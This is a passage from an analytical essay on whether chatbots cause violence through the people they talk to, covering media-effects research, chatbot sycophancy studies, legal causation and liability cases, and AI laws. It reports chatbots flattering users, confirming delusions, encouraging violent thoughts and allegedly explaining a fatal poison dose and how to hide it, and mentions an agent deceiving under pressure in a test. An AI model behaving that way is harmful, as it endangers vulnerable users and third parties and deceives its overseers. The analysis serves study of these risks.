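Most of the effect on militias came from people in villages next to those with reception. The broadcasts added about 6,000 militia members directly and 16,000 through these neighbours, together 29 percent of the militia total. By subtraction, the station accounts for only about 7 percent of the individual violence. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the radio persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. If chatbots worked the same way, a model that included only their users would miss most of the harm.

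The radio was also the voice of the new government, and it made clear that nobody would punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. A chatbot can't easily make that promise. Some of the radio's effect presumably came from the promise rather than from listeners hating their neighbours more.

Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect and whether there was one. Before Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) had used interviews with perpetrators and the timing and content of broadcasts to argue that radio was not a primary cause and mattered only in certain conditions. The two conflict less than they seem to, because if radio caused 10 percent of participation, the other 90 percent would have happened without it.

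Gordon Danning objected that a village's reception is a poor guide to whether anyone there listened. He summarized his critique in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, written for FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group. The point is fair, but random errors in measuring who listened would normally make an effect look smaller than it was. For the result to be spurious, reception would have to be related to something else that caused violence.

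Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) raise the more serious challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Using what they describe as more accurate measures of coverage and participation, they found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with radio coverage, but that coverage had no significant association with how many people took part. They suggest that the broadcasts helped assemble the first group of killers in an area. This would fit Granovetter's model of riots, in which the outcome depends on the few people willing to go first. Areas without radio could have caught up later. A modeller using Rwanda should probably let radio's share of participation range from zero to 10 percent, and should hesitate to apply even that range to a country whose government is trying to prevent violence.

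### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Germany in 2015 and 2016 is a better comparison in that respect. About a million refugees had arrived, and attacks on them were common but illegal. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) covers 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. About two-thirds were damage to refugees' homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

The study measured weekly anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook from posts on the page of the AfD, a far-right party. It measured each municipality's exposure by the share of residents active on that page. In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks increased more in municipalities with high exposure than in others. The AfD's posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks. The link between posts about refugees and attacks was weaker in weeks when big events such as Brexit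 or the European football championship dominated the news.

An early draft of the study drew sharp criticism. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) argued that the two variables might measure essentially the same thing, since a town with many people who hate refugees will have many AfD supporters on Facebook and many attacks, even if neither causes the other. Müller and Schwarz also drew some mockery for using activity on the Facebook page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, to measure general Facebook use. Euronews (2018) quotes Schwarz as replying that they only wanted a sense of "genuine Facebook usage". According to Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018), the statistician Dean Eckles found it suspicious that every robustness check supported the thesis, since good checks should push an analysis until it fails.

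Müller and Schwarz found that the link disappeared during national Facebook outages and local internet failures. This is the best evidence against the objection that both variables just measure local hostility. If they did, the link should have survived the outages, because the people in each town were the same.

The test using Facebook outages is stronger than the one using local internet failures. Facebook had major outages in about nine of the 111 weeks. At the average rate, about 270 incidents would occur in nine weeks, though anything else unusual about those weeks could distort the result. Local internet failures are spread over many places and dates, but judging from the summary statistics, they covered only about 300 municipality-weeks (one municipality in one week). Incidents occurred about once in every 150 municipality-weeks, so if the affected towns were typical, they would have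 had only about two incidents.

The journal version, Müller and Schwarz (2021), still relies on the outages. Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook can spread existing hatred and lead some people to act on it, not that it creates hatred from nothing. A later study supports them. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that after Germany required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, anti-refugee crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The two papers share two authors, so the second isn't a fully independent check. The German evidence makes it more likely than not that online content can increase hate crime, but most of these crimes were minor, and the data give no basis for extrapolating to mass killing.

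### Whether recommendations radicalize viewers

YouTube is more like a chatbot than Facebook posts are, because software chooses what each person gets. Many people feared that it led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) investigated this with 100,000 automated accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Accounts that blindly followed the recommendations got ideologically biased videos, which suggests that the software is at least partly responsible for what people watch.

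Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built bots to find out what real people would have watched without YouTube's recommendations, as Reissman and Gardiner describe in *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*. The bots imitated the viewing histories of 87,988 real users. After a training period, some bots kept watching whatever the real person had watched, while others picked only from YouTube's suggestions. On average, the bots that followed the suggestions watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a history of 120 far-right videos switched to moderate news, the sidebar suggestions became more moderate after about 30 videos.

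So following recommendations can lead to biased videos that are still milder than what some users would choose themselves. Studies of real viewers are consistent with this. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,181 Americans and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) manipulated recommendations for nearly 9,000 people and found little effect on their politics. But the participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

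These results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that chatbots turn moderates into extremists, but they apply only partly to chatbots. None of the studies measured violence. YouTube can recommend only existing videos, most of which are not about the viewer, whereas a chatbot can keep writing new material about one user's own enemies. If it has learned to agree with him, there may be nothing to draw him back towards moderate views.

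### Conversations with chatbots

In the best-known early case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He was 19, lonely and mentally ill, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years. But his stated motive was revenge for the massacre that British troops carried out at Amritsar in 1919, and he had previously applied to join the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police to get near the royal family. Sarai probably didn't give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

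Researchers have since obtained complete records of some harmful conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages and signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that he or she had to kill its employees, but died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

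Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Many participants came from a support group, and the study left out logs without evidence of delusions. It also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it's unclear whether 80 percent is an unusual rate of flattery. Chatbots might flatter people nearly as much when helping with everyday tasks such as tax returns.

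*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for estimating rates. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, which another Claude model classified. In 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300, there was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. In 0.048 percent, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. This is probably an underestimate, because many people never come back to report what they did. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

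Some of these conversations closely resemble the water case. Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to tell users that mundane events proved a conspiracy against them, and the users' stories grew more elaborate with each exchange. In most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion escalated during the conversation, usually with the user seeking it. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, which is a concern for developers who train models on user approval.

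None of this can be converted into a rate of violence. The researchers counted conversations rather than people, and one user may account for dozens. More importantly, they excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they were studying people losing control of their own lives. The data would therefore often omit a user planning an attack.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

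Small errors can greatly distort percentages this low. If 0.02 percent of users had these symptoms and the software wrongly flagged another 0.05 percent, OpenAI would get the same 0.07 percent, more than three times the true figure. Even an exact count wouldn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT, since some users would have had psychosis anyway. Most people with psychosis or suicidal plans don't attack anyone, so treating the 560,000 as potential attackers would be unfair and useless.

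### Fifty thousand coincidences

Reports of killers who had talked to a chatbot raise the same difficulty. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and that 5 in every 100,000 people commit a homicide each year, which is near the world rate of killings. If chatbots have no effect whatever, the number of users who kill someone in a year is

1,000,000,000 × 5/100,000 = 50,000.

If one in 100 of them had told a chatbot about a grudge or a violent thought, there would be 500 disturbing chat logs a year, more than one a day. The exact figures don't matter much. Even if chatbot users were half as violent as other people, there would still be far more coincidental cases than anyone has reported, so a list of cases, however long or horrible, can't show that chatbots cause violence.

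The list also can't rule out that chatbots increase violence. A 1 percent increase would mean 500 extra deaths, which could easily go unnoticed among the changes that gangs, wars and policing cause every year. The list also omits people whom chatbots talked out of violence, because attacks that never happen don't make the news. Chatbots could increase violence overall, reduce it or have almost no effect, and the list would look much the same.

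### Evidence that could establish a cause

Complete chat logs would help investigators in individual cases, including those that have led to lawsuits. The logs could show who first mentioned violence, whether the user hesitated and how the chatbot responded if he did. If the user bought a weapon before he first opened the app, the chatbot did not give him the intention, though it may have kept him from abandoning it. But investigators can't tell from a log what he would have done with no one to talk to.

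A comparison group would give a better estimate of how chatbot use affects the risk of violence. Researchers could match each of a few hundred attackers with people of the same age, sex, criminal record and psychiatric history who had not attacked anyone. If 60 percent of the attackers and 40 percent of the comparison group had used chatbots heavily, the odds ratio would be (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6), or 2.25. Matching on loneliness would be difficult but essential, since loneliness might lead people both to chatbots and to violence.

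Researchers can rerun the same situation with an AI agent, as AISI did with Mythos 5. When AI causes harm through a person's actions, they can rerun only the chatbot's half of the conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives current models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and checks what the models write next. The models still produce behaviour typical of such spirals. Researchers can use this method to compare models, but not to find out whether a person would have recovered if they had been talking to a better model.

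Model changes are the closest thing to an experiment on people, much like the outages in Germany. OpenAI estimates that one update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. If such responses make people ill, fewer users should have shown symptoms after the update than would have without it.

Releasing a new model to a random group of users first would be better still. Suppose that 50 million people get a less flattering model a month before another 50 million do. At the homicide rate above, each group would include about 208 killers in that month, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20 between them. A 10 percent reduction would be too small to distinguish from chance, but a 30 percent reduction would probably be visible if someone could match accounts to criminal records. Signs of psychosis are far more common. At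 0.07 percent, each group would have 35,000 such users in a week. A 10 percent reduction would mean 3,500 fewer, while chance would typically produce a difference of only about 265. A developer could therefore learn within a week or so whether a new model makes delusions less common, but to estimate the effect on the number of attacks, it would still need to know how often delusional users become violent.

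## Assigning causal and moral responsibility

Even if researchers could show that a chatbot contributed to an attack, someone would still have to decide whether its developer shares responsibility with the attacker. The answer affects who has a reason to prevent future attacks, though it doesn't change how many people die in a given scenario. A company that expects to pay for damage from its users' attacks will spend more on safeguards than one that doesn't.

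The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law distinguishes causation, responsibility and liability, which people often confuse. Courts care about causation mainly because it helps to establish responsibility, which is a condition of liability, such as having to pay compensation. The four main tests are whether the harm would have happened anyway, whether the last person to act did so freely and knew what he was doing, whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and who could have prevented it.

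### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Under the legal but-for test, conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that this is more likely than not true of the defendant's conduct.

Statistics alone will rarely get a plaintiff that far. In an earlier invented example, a chatbot raised the number of attackers among its users from 100 to 105 a year. The chance that it caused any particular attack is 5/105, or about 5 percent. In general, if a chatbot multiplies the rate of attacks by R, that chance is

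(R − 1)/R,

which exceeds 50 percent only if R is above 2. The victims of all 105 attacks could therefore sue and lose, although the chatbot caused five of them. The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents an attack. If it talked 20 users out of violence and 25 others into it, the total would still be 105, but the chance in each case would be 25/105, or 24 percent. A chat log might make an individual case much stronger or weaker than this.

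The but-for test also fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the water saboteur used chatbots from two companies, and each would have convinced him without the other. He would still have attacked if either one had been missing, so under the test neither chatbot caused the attack. California courts avoid this result by considering whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, a rule that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces to a 1991 decision. A risk modeller still needs the but-for test to estimate how much one company's safeguards would have helped. In this case they would not have helped at all, even if a court would hold both companies responsible.

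### Was the person's act free and informed?

A dropped match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, but nobody blames the oxygen. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the classic account, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe causes as departures from the normal course of things, with deliberate human acts as the clearest examples. They thought another person's act breaks the causal chain only if it is "free, voluntary and informed", as Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* explains. Suppose one man drops a cigarette in dry bracken, and a second man pours petrol on the fire just as it is about to go out. On their view, the second man caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the first.

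In R v Kennedy (2007), the defendant had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an adult who knew what he was doing. A model that helps someone already set on an attack is in a similar position. A human helper might still be guilty as an accomplice, but that generally requires knowing about the crime and meaning to help, and those requirements are hard to apply to software.

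The chain of causation does not break just because the last person to act does not know what he is doing. In R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a five-year-old found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself. Lawyers call this innocent agency, because the person who performs the act is treated as an instrument of the person who planned it.

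If extremists tell an AI agent to hire a courier who knows nothing about the sabotage, the extremists are in the mother's position and the courier is in the nurse's. The maintainer in July 2026 would also have been like the nurse if he had approved the malicious code, but innocent agency would not have applied, because it requires a guilty person and no human had planned the deception.

Being wrong about the reasons for an act doesn't make someone an innocent agent. Othello believes Iago's lies about Desdemona, but he knows that he is killing her. Hart and Honoré distinguished causing harm from persuading someone to do wrong or giving him the opportunity. They treated the last two as weaker connections to the harm, though either can justify liability. The water saboteur, like Othello, knows what he is doing, so his act would ordinarily break the causal chain back to the chatbot.

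A person's act may not break the chain of causation if illness has impaired their judgment, as Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008) illustrates. A machine at a van factory badly injured Thomas Corr, who became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. His employer admitted fault for the accident but denied liability for the suicide. The House of Lords held it liable. Lord Bingham reasoned that a voluntary, informed decision by an adult of sound mind would have broken the chain, but that Corr had not made one because depression had impaired his judgment. The judges disagreed about whether a person in that condition keeps enough control for a court to reduce the damages.

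Corr's injury was physical, but the defendant in the Massachusetts case Commonwealth v Carter used only words. Michelle Carter, aged 17, had sent her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, many messages encouraging him to kill himself. In July 2014 he began to do so in his truck, became frightened and got out, and she told him by phone to get back in. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because of that instruction and her failure to call for help. He did not rely on the earlier messages, because Roy had broken the chain of causation by getting out. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her argument that the constitution protected what she said.

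The law can treat words as the cause of a death, at least when the speaker presses a vulnerable person at the decisive moment. Courts might extend this to a chatbot that overcomes a frightened user's last hesitation. But Carter knew what Roy was doing, while a company whose software writes to millions of people generally doesn't know about any one conversation. Corr and Roy also harmed only themselves, and if a user attacked strangers, a court would find it harder to discount his choice.

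| Who acts last | Free? | Informed? | Does the act break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who asked a model only for instructions | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Saboteur whom a chatbot convinced | Yes | About the act, not the reasons | Usually |
| User with a severe delusion | Partly | No | Doubtful |
| Engineer under blackmail | Barely | Yes | Doubtful |
| Courier with a parcel he knows nothing about | Yes | No | No |

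### Could the developer have foreseen it?

A defendant can be liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate act if that act was predictable. In Weirum v RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to catch him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable. The teenagers chose to speed, but the station had given them a reason to, and their recklessness was predictable.

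James v Meow Media (2002) arose after a 14-year-old shot three students dead at a Kentucky school. The victims' parents sued companies whose video games, films and websites he had used, and lost. A federal appeals court found his reaction too unusual for the companies to have foreseen, since millions of others had played the same games without killing anyone.

Chatbot cases fall between these two, and whether the harm counts as predictable depends largely on how specific the prediction has to be. Nobody at OpenAI could have named the next user to act on a delusion, but the company's own estimates of psychosis and mania among its users make it quite predictable that some user will. A chatbot also responds to what one person has just typed. If a user writes that he has bought a weapon and is leaving for the water company's offices, the system has received a warning that no game publisher gets,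 although OpenAI's staff may never see it.

### Who could have prevented it?

Courts are more willing to hold someone liable for another person's crime if their job was to prevent it. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords ruled that the government could be liable even though the offenders had acted deliberately, because the guards were there to prevent such acts.

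In Twitter v Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack that Twitter and other companies had helped Islamic State by hosting its content. The court ruled this way mainly because the group had used services that were open to everyone and that the companies had not adapted for it. A developer might compare its chatbot to Twitter, but unlike Twitter, which hosted posts written by the terrorists, a chatbot generates the text itself.

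Judges sometimes order steps to prevent harm without deciding who caused any. In April 2026, a California court ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had argued that he would return to the chatbot to plan threats against her.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding when a failure to prevent harm is negligent. A defendant should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, times the size of the loss, L:

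B < P × L.

The invented water disaster had a probability of 0.01 a year. If a safeguard would cut that to 0.006 and the disaster would cost $1 billion, the safeguard is worth 0.004 × $1 billion, or $4 million a year. A developer who declined to spend $2 million on it would be negligent under the formula, though courts rarely do the arithmetic this explicitly. If a court decides that the saboteur's choice breaks the chain of causation, the developer expects to pay no damages whether or not it buys the safeguard, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

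### Manipulated people and shared blame

Philosophers have long argued about whether a manipulated person deserves blame. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagines four cases in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that nothing relevant changes from each case to the next, which would mean that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame.

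In one reply, the philosopher Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He starts from the premise that ordinary people are responsible for what they do, and concludes that Plum is responsible too, even in the first case, provided that he still reasons about what he wants and acts on it. Anyone who accepts this would blame the water saboteur fully, however skilfully the chatbot manipulated him.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) offers a middle position that fits chatbots better. Ann is a hardworking philosopher who formed her own values over the years. Her colleague Beth is less driven, so their dean has her brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with values like Ann's. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they now think alike, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to examine her values. A conversation almost never bypasses this ability entirely. The saboteur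 could have checked the chatbot's claims at any time during those months. Still, if the chatbot invented evidence and discouraged him from talking to friends, it weakened his ability to judge, and he arguably deserves somewhat less blame than a man who reached the same belief alone.

The chatbot's developer is no less blameworthy because the saboteur also deserves blame. A woman who pays a killer to murder her husband is no less guilty because someone else pulled the trigger, and hiring a second killer wouldn't reduce her guilt either. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called it a mistake to think that people who bring about a result together each produce only a share of it. A court can, however, divide compensation by ordering one defendant to pay 70 percent and another 30, and the victims can't collect more than their total loss.

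Risk models can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the sabotage kills 300 people and needs both the chatbot's encouragement and a guard who leaves a gate open. A safeguard that prevented either one would have saved all 300 people. An analyst who splits the deaths between the chatbot and the guard would value each safeguard at 150 lives, which is too low, and one who adds the two safeguards' benefits together would count 600 lives saved when only 300 could be.

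### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

The fullest ruling so far comes from Garcia v Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. He had had long conversations with fictional characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Both companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case.

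In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's lawsuit continue. She decided only whether Garcia's factual allegations, if proved, could support a claim. She ruled that the app counted as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in it. She also found that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech at all.

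This case will not establish whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the filings in this and related cases contain no admission of liability.

In Raine v OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI's answer touches on nearly all the tests above. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) adds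 that OpenAI blamed his misuse of the service. His earlier suicidal thoughts help OpenAI less than they may seem to, because although they make it more likely that he would have died anyway, they also make it easier to argue that his decision was not free and that a careful company should have foreseen the danger.

The reported rulings in the cases against OpenAI mostly concern procedure. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them. Another judge allowed a federal case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, to continue alongside one in a state court. The Daily Journal (2026) explains that the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and the federal case about whether it contributed to his suicide. If both reach trial, two courts will consider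 largely the same conversations in relation to different deaths. In the federal case, Soelberg's estate can argue, as in Corr, that he was not of sound mind. In the state case, OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's own act came between its software and his mother's death.

Some claims come closer to the mass violence in catastrophic risk models, including those over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, has sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked for one of these suits to be dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's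 Crimes*). The widow has replied that the right to free speech does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court accepts that OpenAI had no duty, it need not decide what caused the shooting.

The second is a set of separate but coordinated suits filed in October 2026 by the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them in detail. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They give examples of the chatbot encouraging delusions and assisting violence, and they argue that its flattery manipulates users and makes them dependent. This approach may avoid much of the difficulty with intervening acts, because a state can often prove that a company misled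 its customers without proving that the product caused a particular death. Florida had already brought similar claims in June, and in September a federal judge sent that suit back to a state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

James Gates's suit, filed in San Francisco in autumn 2026, matches the water case more closely because he alleges that the chatbot changed what his wife believed and then told her how to act on it. Gates says ChatGPT fed her delusion that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. She later asked about oleander, a poisonous plant, presenting herself as the one in danger. According to the Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show the chatbot explaining what dose could be fatal and how to hide it. When she asked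 whether an autopsy would detect it, the chatbot told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence, so Gates must first prove that someone poisoned him. If he does, OpenAI can argue that his wife made a deliberate choice, and he can argue that the chatbot helped convince her it was self-defence. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police.

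### How two state laws treat the person in between

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They do not set out who must compensate a victim, but each has to define the catastrophes it covers, which means addressing harm that people carry out.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has no general rule about people who act between the model and the harm. A model need only "materially contribute" to the deaths, so its expert-level help with a weapon can count even if a terrorist freely chose to carry out the attack. Human involvement matters much more for other crimes, such as murder and theft. These count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and if a human who did the same thing would be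 guilty of the crime.

The list does not include persuasion, but the law may cover some of it indirectly. It expressly includes theft by false pretences, a crime of deception. An AI agent that tricked a nurse into giving a fatal injection might also qualify, because a human who did so would be guilty of murder through an innocent agent. It is less clear whether the law covers an AI that talks a willing man into murder. California treats a person who encourages a murder as guilty of it if he means to help, but it's uncertain how that test would apply to a chatbot that merely agrees with its user. The attacker's own decision might also count as human intervention, which would keep the water case outside the law.

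New York went further at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, covered a model acting on its own in a way that would amount to soliciting or aiding a serious crime. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower standard than California's. That is right about weapons, since California has no probable-consequence test, but the New York text was arguably broader on persuasion.

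An amendment in March 2026 repealed the 2025 text, including its rule on intervening human actors, before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that California's wording replaced much of the text, although some New York provisions survived. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

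### The strike on the school in Minab

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including much military use of AI, but the best-known recent dispute about whether a human really made the final decision involves military use.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system that Palantir supplies to the US military, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

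The companies give a different account. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Palantir's Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June).

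Both accounts could be true. An officer may well have approved the strike, and the software may have worked as its makers intended but used information that was years old. For Hart and Honoré, though, the officer's approval would break the causal chain only if it was informed, and an officer who believed that the school was a military building did not know what he was approving. He would be more like the nurse with the bottle than the man with the petrol, although in this case nobody in the chain may have meant to kill children.

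The time available for each decision also matters. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. This is a rough guide, because planners may have studied many of the targets for months. To judge the claim about a human decision, investigators would need to know whether the system proposed the school as a target, whether it showed how old the information was, whether the warnings reached the person who approved the strike, and how often approvers rejected targets.

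If the officer had no real chance to notice the mistake, blaming him alone would fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In automated systems, Elish argues, the human operator often absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Something like this happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was careless, but Uber had built a system that relied on a bored person to catch its rare mistakes.

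### When no person acts last

If an AI agent with access to the waterworks shuts off the disinfection and people die, no person's free and informed act comes between the agent's action and the deaths. The other tests still apply to people earlier in the causal chain, including the developer, the water company and whoever gave the agent its task.

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. With older machines, either the manufacturer or the operator usually could. A machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so in some cases neither can predict and control it, and it would be unjust to blame them.

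The usual objection to Matthias's gap is that somebody chose to use the machine despite its unpredictability. A company that can't predict what its agent will do usually knows this, so connecting the agent to a town's water supply may be reckless. The gap is therefore probably narrow. It's widest for an agent that passes every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody thought of, and it shrinks each time a developer publishes a report of another incident. The July 2026 test, for example, made deception by an agent under pressure much easier to foresee. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

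The law has long had rules on compensation for harm caused by dangerous things that get out of control. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords made him pay even though he had not been careless himself. But in Rickards v Lothian (1913), a stranger had deliberately blocked a basin and left the tap running, and the building's owner did not have to pay for the flood. If courts applied these rules to AI, which is far from certain, a company might be strictly liable for what its agent did but not for what a malicious person did after talking to its chatbot.

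A recent ruling and a recent law also make it hard for a company to blame its AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares. California went further in 2025 with AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault, so a developer could still blame someone who used its AI to sabotage a water system.

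Criminal law is harder to apply to direct AI action, because serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. A thief who sends an agent to empty bank accounts is guilty because the agent is only his tool. If an agent seized the treatment works for a purpose nobody had given it, the victims' families could probably sue the companies that built and connected it. Prosecutors might charge someone with recklessness, but they would probably find nobody who had committed murder.

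## Detecting harm that passes through people

If an AI agent shuts off the disinfection at a water treatment plant, the plant's computers will normally record the command, the time and the account that gave it. If a chatbot persuades a man to shut it off, the chatbot's developer has months of messages about a water company, but the police have no evidence until he breaks in.

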